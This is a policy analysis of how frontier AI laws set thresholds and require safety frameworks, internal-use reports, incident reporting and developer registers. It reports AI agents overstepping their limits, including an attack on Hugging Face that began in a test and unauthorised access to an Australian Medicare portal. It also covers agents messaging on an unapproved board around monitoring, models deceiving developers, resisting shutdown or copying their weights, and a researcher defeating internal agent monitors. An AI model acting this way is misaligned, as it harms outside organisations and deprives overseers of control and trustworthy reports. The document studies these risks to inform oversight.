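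One objection is that a company could split its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. California's law and the FRONTIER Act already count affiliates when they measure revenue.

A harder objection to a spending threshold is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies well below it. If many small developers could build a model that helps people make biological weapons, a rule for the largest companies would miss most of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer, though they think the largest companies would still need rules of their own. California's legislature recognised the same problem in its 2025 law, which says that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks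 in future and that further legislation may then be needed.

A spending test also has counting problems. Large technology companies use the same engineers and data centres for many purposes, so someone has to decide what share of that spending counts as general-purpose AI research. But these problems look more manageable than those of measuring compute, because companies already keep audited accounts and spending is likely to change more slowly than training methods.

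A law can target both models and companies. California's law starts with a compute test, but its duties for large developers include internal governance and security, which concern the company as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a hybrid a sensible intermediate step. The law's main weakness is that the required framework covers only a large developer's frontier models, leaving out its other models even if they are dangerous.

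### What technical progress does to a fixed threshold

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing. If, for example, the computing needed halved each year, a developer could match the example model, trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, using 5.5 × 10^25 after one year, below the American threshold. After four years it would need about 7 × 10^24, below the European threshold too.

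As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to train models that exceed a compute threshold but are no longer remarkable. Mondaq reported in 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations, but that analysts expected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The same threshold can therefore cover ordinary models while missing a dangerous one that was trained efficiently. Raising the threshold would exclude more dangerous models, and lowering it would cover more ordinary ones.

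Distillation further weakens the link between compute and capability. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", and the student can come close to the teacher's ability with far less training compute. Curl argues that officials may need to add the teacher's compute to the student's, since a developer could otherwise train a large model and release a small one that the law doesn't cover. This would be practical when one company makes both models, but much harder when the student learns from a competitor's model, because the student's developer may not know how much compute was used to train the teacher.

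No threshold based on training can account for the computing a model does when it is used. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and does better on many tasks when it has more time. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Part of their criticism concerned reinforcement learning, which California's 2025 law now counts, but the law still leaves out the computing a model uses to answer questions.

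Adding the computing used to run a model to the total would make the threshold measure popularity as much as capability. Producing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 10^12 for the example model, so a service that produced 10^14 tokens would use 10^26 operations even if the model had learned nothing new. A better response is to keep compute as a first filter and use another test for models that are more capable than expected from their training compute.

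### How laws provide for updating

The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do without new legislation. The Commission has not yet changed the 10^25 threshold, which remains in the version of the Act consolidated to 27 July 2026. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to exceed the threshold within months (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory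 threshold a looming test*).

California gives its officials less power to change which developers and models are covered. *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. Early versions of the 2025 law gave the Attorney General similar power to change which developers it covered, but legislators removed it. The Department of Technology now recommends changes, which take effect only if the legislature passes them.

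The California Department of Technology took public comments until June 2026, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Those criteria favour tests based on compute or money over tests based on capability, but they only partly support a spending test because outsiders cannot easily check a private company's accounts.

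The FRONTIER Act would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce to review its thresholds at least every two years. The official could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The official must also consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, yet those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If a developer found a way to build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary could not extend the law to cover it, and Congress would have to amend the law. Letting the Under Secretary lower the thresholds, or adding a power to designate individual models, would solve this problem.

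## What would AI developers have to publish or report?

A covered developer must write a safety framework, publish a report when it releases a model, and regularly send officials a summary of the risks from using models inside the company. California's law is a good starting point because it is already in force and other American measures resemble it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft of the federal bill closely tracked the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

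### Before and during training

American laws require developers to report very little before or during training. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not require developers to tell anyone about a planned or current training run. Large developers must explain how they protect unreleased model weights from theft, but they can do so in general terms, without mentioning any particular model. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register before developing a frontier model. They would have to provide details of their owners, offices and contacts, but not their training plans.

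Europe's two-week notice to the Commission is closer to a pre-training notice, because it may be due before training starts if the developer already knows that the model will cross the threshold. President Biden's rescinded executive order went further and required developers to report planned and ongoing training above its compute threshold, along with their security measures and adversarial test results.

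A useful notice of a planned training run would include the expected training compute, the dates, the protections for the weights and the points at which the developer will stop to test the model. The developer could not say much about danger, since nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The notice would mainly give officials time to ask questions before the company's staff start using the model. It should probably be confidential. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that early news of a training run is sensitive business information that competitors could use.

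### The frontier AI framework

In California, a large developer has to write a framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework deals with catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

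- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

In the framework, the developer must explain how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews that decision and those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework also covers outside assessors, security, incidents, internal governance and the standards the company follows. A separate item covers risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

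The law sets these topics but lets each developer decide its own policy on them. Developers choose their own danger thresholds, and the law sets no minimum strictness. Because developers must also follow whatever they publish, a specific promise creates more legal exposure than a vague one, such as a promise only to consider suitable safeguards, which is hard to break.

Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change to its framework, such as dropping a promise, has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

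The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, keeps most of California's list. It would also let the Under Secretary of Commerce set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could stop companies from complying with vague answers. The bill calls for a review before any internal use, not only extensive use as in California, but it omits California's separate item on managing the risks that follow from internal use.

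### The transparency report at release

A developer must publish its transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under their frameworks. A system card that includes all this meets the requirement.

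The timing gives outsiders no chance to raise concerns before release. The law doesn't require any particular test or specify how detailed a summary must be, so one company could comply with a long system card and another with a few paragraphs. It does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

The FRONTIER Act would require the report to be in a format that software can read, which would make companies easier to compare. A developer that released a model in confidence for security reasons could send the report to the Under Secretary and publish it later. The bill's ban on false statements is narrower than California's. It covers only statements in the transparency report that the developer knows are inaccurate or misleading, so it would not cover a company's false claims about its framework.

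### What developers may leave out

California lets developers redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the original for five years but do not have to send the state a copy.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the unredacted version to the Under Secretary. This is an improvement, because an official could check whether a redaction was hiding a trade secret or a bad test result. But the bill also adds "risk-prevention mechanisms" to what developers may redact. A safety framework consists largely of these mechanisms, so a company could withhold much of what the public most needs to see.

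| Measure | Main documents and who receives them | Timing | Notable feature | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Framework and transparency reports to the public; internal-use summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | Framework reviewed yearly; report by release; summaries every three months | Company keeps unredacted versions for five years | AGORA |
| RAISE Act, New York | Framework to the public; internal-use summaries to the state | Takes effect 1 January 2027; summaries every three months | Large developers must also register | CSIS; The Paypers; Charnock and colleagues |
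| SB 315, Illinois | Framework to the public | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Independent audits from 2028 | CSIS; Tam |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Notice of crossing the compute threshold to the Commission; model report to its AI Office | Notice within two weeks | Model report describes use in developing, overseeing or evaluating models | European Commission; Charnock and colleagues |
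| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Framework and transparency reports to the public; internal-use summaries to the Commerce Department | Framework due a year after enactment at the earliest; summaries every three months | Commerce Department receives unredacted versions | U.S. House of Representatives |

All of these measures also let developers publish their frameworks in redacted or summarised form.

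### Why rules based on release miss internal use

Developers publish a transparency report when customers can first use a model, but by then their own staff may have relied on it for some time. They don't have to publish one for a model that never reaches customers. The OpenAI model involved in the July breach of Hugging Face had not been released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

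Internal use matters most when a model helps to build other models. A faulty or compromised model could introduce weaknesses into the company's code, distort its safety research or corrupt the training data for the next model. The harm might then appear in a different model, and the company would have no reason to mention the earlier model in that model's transparency report. Companies also use models for ongoing work, such as experiments and tests, that does not lead to a particular release.

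Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if the company uses it for "privileged" tasks, which include AI research, producing training data, testing models and maintaining core infrastructure. Earlier papers counted only models that nobody outside the company could use. The newer definition seems better because a coding model that anyone can buy may also be rewriting its developer's training software. Outsiders who test the public version don't learn what permissions the model has inside the company.

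California addresses this gap by requiring large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests. The office's annual public report covers only safety incidents, so the public may never learn anything from the summaries.

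New York requires similar summaries. The FRONTIER Act would also require them, but the Under Secretary would have to agree to any change of schedule. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the summaries.

These rules are much clearer about when a summary is due than about what it should contain. California's law does not list the questions an assessment must answer. The phrase "any assessment" could even mean that a developer that assessed nothing in a quarter has nothing to send. The European Code is slightly more specific, since it calls for a description of how a company has used a model to build or check other models, but it doesn't define how much detail is enough.

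### What a report on internal use should contain

Charnock and colleagues, who work at the research organisation MATS, propose questions in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance.

A developer would report on capabilities by explaining how its internal models differ from its public ones and how the internal models score on tests of AI research and software engineering. It would also report what share of the computing it uses to run models internally goes to those doing privileged work. A threshold based on training compute doesn't count this computing. These facts would show outsiders how fast AI was progressing inside the company.

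The information could also help competitors work out a developer's research plans. If a developer revealed that it had moved much of its computing to automated research, competitors might rush to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing general trends and giving exact figures to regulators or trusted evaluators. They also admit that the best models may soon score too well on the proposed tests for the results to be informative. A plain description of any large jump in ability, for example in hacking, would probably stay useful for longer.

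The usage questions cover what work the models do, how long they run without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The answers would help outsiders judge how much damage an undetected error could do. A model that suggests a line of code to an engineer is much less worrying than one that changes training software for days without supervision.

Companies may worry about revealing valuable working methods, or about the public reaction if they admit to little human oversight. A general description would protect most of the methods, and OpenAI has already disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding tool, to monitor and debug a training run. The worry about public reaction is harder to address. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers benefit from finding bad practices early, but a company rushing to release a model may disagree.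 I think this is a reason to make disclosure compulsory.

Developers would report their safety mitigations, including the systems that monitor a model, the limits on what it can do and the company's attempts to defeat its own safeguards. They would also report how their models score on tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning the pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. Outside experts could then find weaknesses the company had missed. However, a detailed account of a monitoring system could help an attacker or a misaligned model get around it.

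Charnock and colleagues therefore separate training methods that shape a model's behaviour, which are fairly safe to publish, from details of how particular safeguards work, which should go to trusted parties. The distinction is sensible, but the public would have to rely on others to judge whether the safeguards work.

Governance disclosures would cover who can use the internal models, which uses the company forbids, how employees can raise concerns and what happens when a model behaves badly. They would help outsiders assess the risk from a rogue employee, or from a small group with sole control of a very capable system. However, a company that had to publish its findings might avoid examining its own practices closely. It might also point to a competitor with weaker rules as a reason not to improve. Confidential reviews would make companies less reluctant to examine themselves, but would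 also make it harder to compare companies.

If companies cannot answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
- How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

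One proposal is for companies to write a separate report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of AI changes significantly, instead of adding a chapter to each system card. A company whose risks had hardly changed could mostly confirm its previous report. This schedule fits internal use of AI well because companies can change their models and permissions at any time. But someone would have to define a significant change, and companies would mostly decide for themselves whether one had happened.

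The proposal is a reasoned list of questions and does not measure what answering them would cost. Charnock and colleagues also think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because the companies' published frameworks create a record that others can later use against them. I think this is too optimistic for internal use, where few outsiders could discover that a statement was wrong.

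### What one company's report reveals

Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview shows how much a company can already disclose. Charnock and colleagues cite three facts from it. Anthropic used the model widely inside the company during the later stages of its development. Before allowing wide use, the company set aside 24 hours to test whether the model was misaligned. Staff also reported that the model made them about four times as productive on average. A separate system card gave detailed test results and disclosed a large jump in hacking ability before Anthropic released the model.

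This shows readers that Mythos was doing substantial work before outsiders could use it and that the company had a formal check in place. A report that covered only the minimum items in California's law would have included few of those facts.

But a reader cannot judge from the same facts how safe that use was. A day of testing might catch obvious misbehaviour, but its length does not show how good the tests were. The average productivity figure does not show whether engineers finished routine code faster or let the model run long experiments with little supervision. The second would be a much greater concern.

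David Rein of METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents inside the company. According to his March 2026 account, he found several new vulnerabilities. He could not have found them by reading a published document, however detailed.

### Reporting on AI that helps build its successors

Lau and colleagues list disclosure and audit duties on recursive self-improvement among the planned changes to the FRONTIER Act. Trahan released an outline of the revision on 19 November but had not published the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). So it is not yet clear exactly what developers would disclose, who would receive it or how much AI involvement would trigger the duty.

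A duty to report "progress" towards recursive self-improvement would be difficult to apply, because researchers have no agreed way to measure it. Lawmakers could instead ask for facts that companies can count. Charnock and colleagues' questions about human review and unsupervised work would be a good start. Suppose human experts reviewed 90% of changes to a company's training process one year and 20% the next. Officials would know that people were checking much less of the work behind the next model, even if nobody agreed whether it counted as recursive self-improvement.

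The review method would matter as much as the percentage, because a company could report a high figure by having engineers glance at thousands of AI-written changes.

### OpenAI's blueprint and an outside critique

OpenAI proposed public reporting on recursive self-improvement several months before Trahan's outline. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) set out a plan for a federal law based on state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Companies would publish frameworks and transparency reports explaining how they evaluate severe risks, decide whether to release a model and track recursive self-improvement. They could make "appropriate redactions" for security, trade secrets and proprietary information.

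Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would also need a federal evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Certified outside organisations would separately assess internal deployments and progress towards recursive self-improvement. The federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

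The plan goes well beyond existing American law, especially on internal use. It would suit OpenAI in some ways, since one set of national rules would replace several state ones and no official could stop a release. However, companies would have to report only incidents involving "deployed models". If that means models available to customers, the requirement would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which happened the following month.

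*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, examines provision by provision what it would take to make the plan work. Khan considers the transparency duties the easiest part to introduce, because companies have already published suitable documents and California and Europe have already listed what such documents should contain. Her main objection is that the developer would write both the framework and the report and decide what to leave out of them. The permitted redactions are broad enough to cover almost anything, and the annual audit would check whether the company followed its framework, not whether its report was complete.

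Khan wants the law to specify what each report must contain, how often it is due and where companies must file it. She also wants a regulator to receive an unredacted copy and someone to settle disputes over redactions. The FRONTIER Act, introduced about a month after her critique, would give the regulator an unredacted copy and let the Under Secretary set procedures for redactions, but it leaves unclear who would settle disputes. Her criticism also applies to California's law, which lets companies keep their unredacted reports to themselves.

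She also objects that the plan relies on measurements that do not yet exist, most clearly for recursive self-improvement. This is a strong argument against setting a legal limit on recursive self-improvement now, but a weaker one against disclosure, because several years of figures on human review might help researchers develop a better measure.

The missed-deadline rule worries Khan too, because companies would face the least scrutiny when CAISI was busiest. She suggests a short extension instead of automatic permission to release. Eight days after OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic published a stricter one that would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests.

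Khan warns that Congress could displace the state laws on the day a federal law took effect, while CAISI might need years to develop its tests and approve assessors. Companies could then stop sending California their quarterly summaries before any federal office was ready to receive them. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement was working.

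## How would governments learn that something has gone wrong?

Developers publish frameworks and send risk summaries on a schedule, but a serious accident can happen at any time. Laws therefore also require developers to report critical safety incidents soon after they happen. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists incident reporting, transparency and safety frameworks as main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. An incident-reporting rule has to specify what counts as an incident, when the reporting period starts, how long it lasts, whom the developer must tell, and what the public learns.

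### What counts as an incident

California's law covers four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to produce it does not count.

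The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, has a similar list but drops the injury condition for stolen weights and loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the bill's four triggers therefore require no harm. The bill does not define "loss of control", so the phrase could cover any model that escapes a test environment, or only one that its developer cannot shut down.

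Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a broader bill on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers to report a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to other systems. They would also have to report any attempted theft of model weights if it had a credible chance of success.

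Moran's bill also covers some dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, so a report could be due before anything had gone wrong. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models the bill covered.

Europe's Code of Practice mostly defines serious incidents by their consequences, such as death, property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company.

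### Deadlines and recipients

| Measure | Usual deadline | Urgent cases | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | 15 days | 24 hours | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an authority such as the police |
| RAISE Act, New York, and SB 315, Illinois | 72 hours | 24 hours | State authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the type of incident | Included in the tiers | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
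| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | 72 hours | 24 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce; in urgent cases, law enforcement |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | Sooner, as the Secretary decides | Secretary of Commerce, who then informs Congress |

The European deadlines are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A shorter deadline for a breach than for a death makes sense because an early warning helps most while the damage can still spread, and a breach or a failing power grid can quickly affect other organisations.

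When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. In California, developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours would start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This is stricter, because a company could not delay the deadline by waiting to finish its investigation. The short deadline is workable because the developer could amend its report later.

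Moran's bill would require the Secretary to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours about any report of imminent or ongoing serious harm. A separate 30-day limit seems, as drafted, to apply only to follow-up reports. If so, Congress might never hear about a less urgent incident that a developer described fully in its first report.

The public would learn much less. California's annual public report on incidents does not name the companies involved. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar report to Congress and the President from 2028, containing only anonymised and aggregated information. To keep readers from guessing which company was involved, officials might have to remove most of the useful detail. Moran's bill would exempt the reports from freedom of information requests and would not require a public summary.

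### Testing the definitions on two events

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. It disclosed this the next day.

In June, OpenAI agents had also gained access to an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the government on 10 September. Neither event is known to have killed or injured anyone.

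| Measure | Would the developer have to report the Hugging Face attack? | Would it have to report the Medicare access? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Probably not, unless the deception clause applies | Probably not, unless the deception clause applies |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Yes, if escaping a test counts as loss of control | Yes, if entering the portal counts as loss of control |
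| AI Incident Reporting Act | Probably, because the model showed serious hacking ability | Yes, if the agents tried to get in without permission |
| EU Code of Practice | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach |

California's law is likely to miss both events because it requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes injury. An AI system can break into a company or a government service, and its developer can fail to notice or stop it, without anyone being injured. The law also has a clause on catastrophic harm, but neither event came close to its definition of a catastrophe. A report triggered by either condition would come too late to serve as a warning.

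The deception clause might still cover the Hugging Face attack. METR's August investigation found that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved. A prosecutor could argue that the agents were getting around the company's monitoring, but would also have to show deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether the clause applied.

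Exceptions for testing create a similar problem. Legislators have good reason to include them, because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests and should not have to report it every time they succeed. But a model that escapes a test can cause damage. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the Department of Homeland Security power to shut down dangerous systems, requires companies to report incidents within 15 days. It excludes anything that happens in "structured testing" and covers only systems offered to third parties, according to Broadband Breakfast. The Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover the event that its sponsors were responding to.

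Moran's exception is narrower. A developer could leave an attempt to evade control unreported only if it was caused solely by a test designed to provoke that behaviour, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour did not suggest that the model would act similarly in production. OpenAI's test encouraged agents to hack, but presumably not to attack an outside company. Even if the exception applied, the separate clause on hacking capabilities would probably have required a report. A simpler exception would cover only tests whose effects stayed inside the test environment.

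No reporting deadline would have made much difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI disclosed its role within about a day. That was well before the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline, which would have fallen on 23 July, and California's 15-day deadline, which would have fallen on 4 August. The more important question is whether a less willing company would have had to report the attack at all.

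The deadlines matter more in the Medicare case. Even if OpenAI learned of the access on 31 August, it took ten days to tell the government, which would be too slow for a 72-hour or seven-day rule. Its report would meet a 15-day rule only if the company learned of the access on or after 26 August.

But the longest delay was the period of at least a month between the access in June and OpenAI's discovery of it in August, which none of the deadlines in the table would have shortened. A developer that reviews its agents' activity every day will find, and have to report, more incidents than one that rarely looks. In California, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million if it finds an incident and fails to report it, but it has not missed the deadline if it never finds the incident. A deadline that starts at discovery therefore gives companies no reason to look for incidents,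 and may discourage them from looking.

In the Medicare case, a report to California or the US Commerce Department would not by itself have reached the Australian government. None of the American deadlines in the table requires the developer to notify the organisation its model attacked, though that organisation is often best placed to limit the damage.

OpenAI told CBS News that it had reviewed its models' activity and notified affected organisations (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The company also set out a disclosure framework in September. These steps are useful but voluntary. California's subpoena and later lawsuit could force the disclosure of more information, but only about events that officials already suspected.

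The FRONTIER Act also would not guarantee that the public heard about a similar attack, because developers would report incidents to the Under Secretary in confidence. A release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office on the bill's introduction quoted a supporter who said that such an incident should not stay "behind closed doors". Congress could keep the first report confidential and still require a public account once the company had fixed the weakness.

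### Near misses and incidents a developer should have found

Trahan's November outline of a revised FRONTIER Act would extend reporting to near misses and to incidents the developer should have known about. Both changes address weaknesses that the 2026 events exposed.

A near miss is an event that could easily have caused serious harm but did not. Suppose an agent obtains the password to a hospital's computer system but can't get in because the hospital happened to change it that morning. The developer still learns almost as much about its safeguards as it would from a successful attack. Officials who learned of it could warn other developers whose agents might do the same.

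Moran's bill already includes near misses, but only if serious harm was reasonably likely and only something unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it. The hospital example would qualify because the password change had nothing to do with those safeguards. It would not qualify if the developer's own monitoring system had stopped the agent.

This keeps the number of reports down but leaves out some valuable warnings. If an agent gets past four safeguards and the fifth stops it, the developer has had a narrow escape, even though its defences technically worked. Developers could perhaps report these cases in their quarterly summaries instead of within days.

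Under a "should have known" standard, officials would judge a developer by what a reasonably careful one would have discovered, so a company could no longer protect itself by neglecting to look. In the Medicare case, they would ask whether ordinary monitoring would have revealed the access in June. If so, OpenAI could have been late long before August.

The standard works only if officials can say what reasonable monitoring involves. After an incident, the crucial line in a log looks obvious, even if it was one of millions that nobody had a particular reason to read. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring developers to record what their agents do on outside systems and to check those records at set intervals. A developer that followed those rules and still missed an incident would have a good defence. Without such rules, the company and the government would have to argue about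 each case afterwards, possibly in court.

### The case against wide definitions

The main practical objection to a wide definition is that officials could receive more reports than they can read. Moran's list includes attempts to "circumvent safeguards", which could cover anything from an attack on a hospital to a coding agent that disables a troublesome software check. Suppose a company's agents complete a million tasks a day, and one task in 10,000 involves something that fits the wording of the law. The company would have to file 100 reports a day. If each took an official half a day to investigate, that company alone would keep 50 officials busy.

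The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review every report from a developer, so officials might have to read hundreds of trivial reports before reaching a serious warning. Heavy penalties would make this worse, because a company that was unsure whether an event counted would have good reason to report it. The FRONTIER Act sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation and treats each day as a separate violation. Moran's bill allows up to $2 million on the same daily basis.

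This objection is strong against requiring a separate, urgent report for every suspicious act, but weaker against counting incidents that cause no harm. Officials could require immediate reports when a model enters an outside system without permission, when someone steals its weights, or when its developer cannot stop it. Companies could group minor cases by type and report how often each occurs, since a rising count would be a useful warning.

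Moran's bill instructs the Secretary to describe the reporting categories clearly and to avoid unnecessary duplication, so Commerce could set up such a system by regulation. How well it worked would depend largely on whether Commerce had enough technical staff. A narrow definition would reduce their workload, but they would never see the patterns in smaller failures.

### What aviation and cybersecurity suggest

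American aviation shows why near misses are worth reporting. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots, controllers and others report safety incidents in confidence. NASA runs it and removes names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, receives reports with names attached only if they concern accidents or crimes. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Separately, airlines must immediately report accidents and a short list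 of serious incidents.

Governments could copy this combination of a short compulsory list and a broader protected channel for frontier AI. Anonymity would be harder to provide. The protection would also need a different basis, because a pilot who reports a mistake is admitting a personal error, whereas an AI company may have chosen to save money on monitoring. Individual engineers are closer to pilots in this respect, but reports from them also raise the question of whistleblower protection.

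Cybersecurity is a closer comparison because companies do the reporting. In the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, Congress set a 72-hour deadline for reporting a serious incident, starting when the company reasonably believes it has occurred. Congress also restricted the use of these reports in lawsuits and enforcement. If a company fails to report, the federal cybersecurity agency can subpoena the information and pass it to prosecutors or regulators. A company therefore has more legal protection if it reports an incident itself than if the agency has to subpoena the information.

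Overload is less of a concern for frontier AI than under that law. In 2024, the agency estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, while a frontier AI rule would cover a handful. Officials could therefore know each company well and agree with it on sensible categories. The number of agents each company runs would be a bigger problem than the number of companies.

Moran's bill offers developers similar protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, and no government could use the information to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it. Officials could still use the information to prevent a danger to the public or to enforce the reporting duty, and a court could still hold the company liable based on other evidence. The FRONTIER Act's reporting provisions contain no comparable protection. State attorneys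 general who opted in would receive the reports and could also sue developers that broke the transparency rules, so a company's lawyers might be cautious about what it reported.

Moran's bill may protect companies too much. The aviation waiver excludes deliberate violations, but his bill would protect a report about reckless conduct as fully as one about an honest mistake. Its ban on using reports to regulate the developer could also cause disputes if officials wanted to require a new safeguard after several similar incidents. A better rule would protect prompt and honest reports of unintended failures, let officials use all reports to improve safety standards, and withdraw protection from a company that hid an incident or avoided looking for it.

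## How could governments track who is training powerful AI?

Officials can notice that a developer hasn't filed an incident report only if they know the developer exists. They can find developers by asking them to register or by tracking the main inputs to training: chips, rented computing power and electricity. Registration relies on developers to come forward, while tracking inputs relies more on chip makers, cloud companies and power suppliers, which have less reason to hide a training run.

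### Registers of developers and models

New York's portal covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Paypers. The state will learn from registrations which companies accept that the law applies to them. This adds little information about well-known companies, and the well-funded laboratory with almost no revenue described earlier would not have to register.

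The FRONTIER Act would create the first federal register of frontier developers, and the public could read it. The most useful part is probably the information on beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, though perhaps only the Commerce Department would see this part. It could show that a foreign government holds a stake through an investment fund, or that two apparently separate laboratories have the same owner.

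*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments register models as well. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would tell the government the model's size, its training compute, the amount and source of its training data, the hardware used, the security around it and the results of any tests. The developer would confirm or update the entry twice a year. Officials could then see, for example, how much less compute each new generation needed to reach the same test score.

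Other industries already face stricter rules than the proposed AI register, which would require no licence or inspection and would mostly collect information that developers already have. McKernon and colleagues point out that chemical companies must register every substance they make in or import into the European Union in quantities above one tonne a year. American laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens must register, accept inspections and let officials check the backgrounds of key staff.

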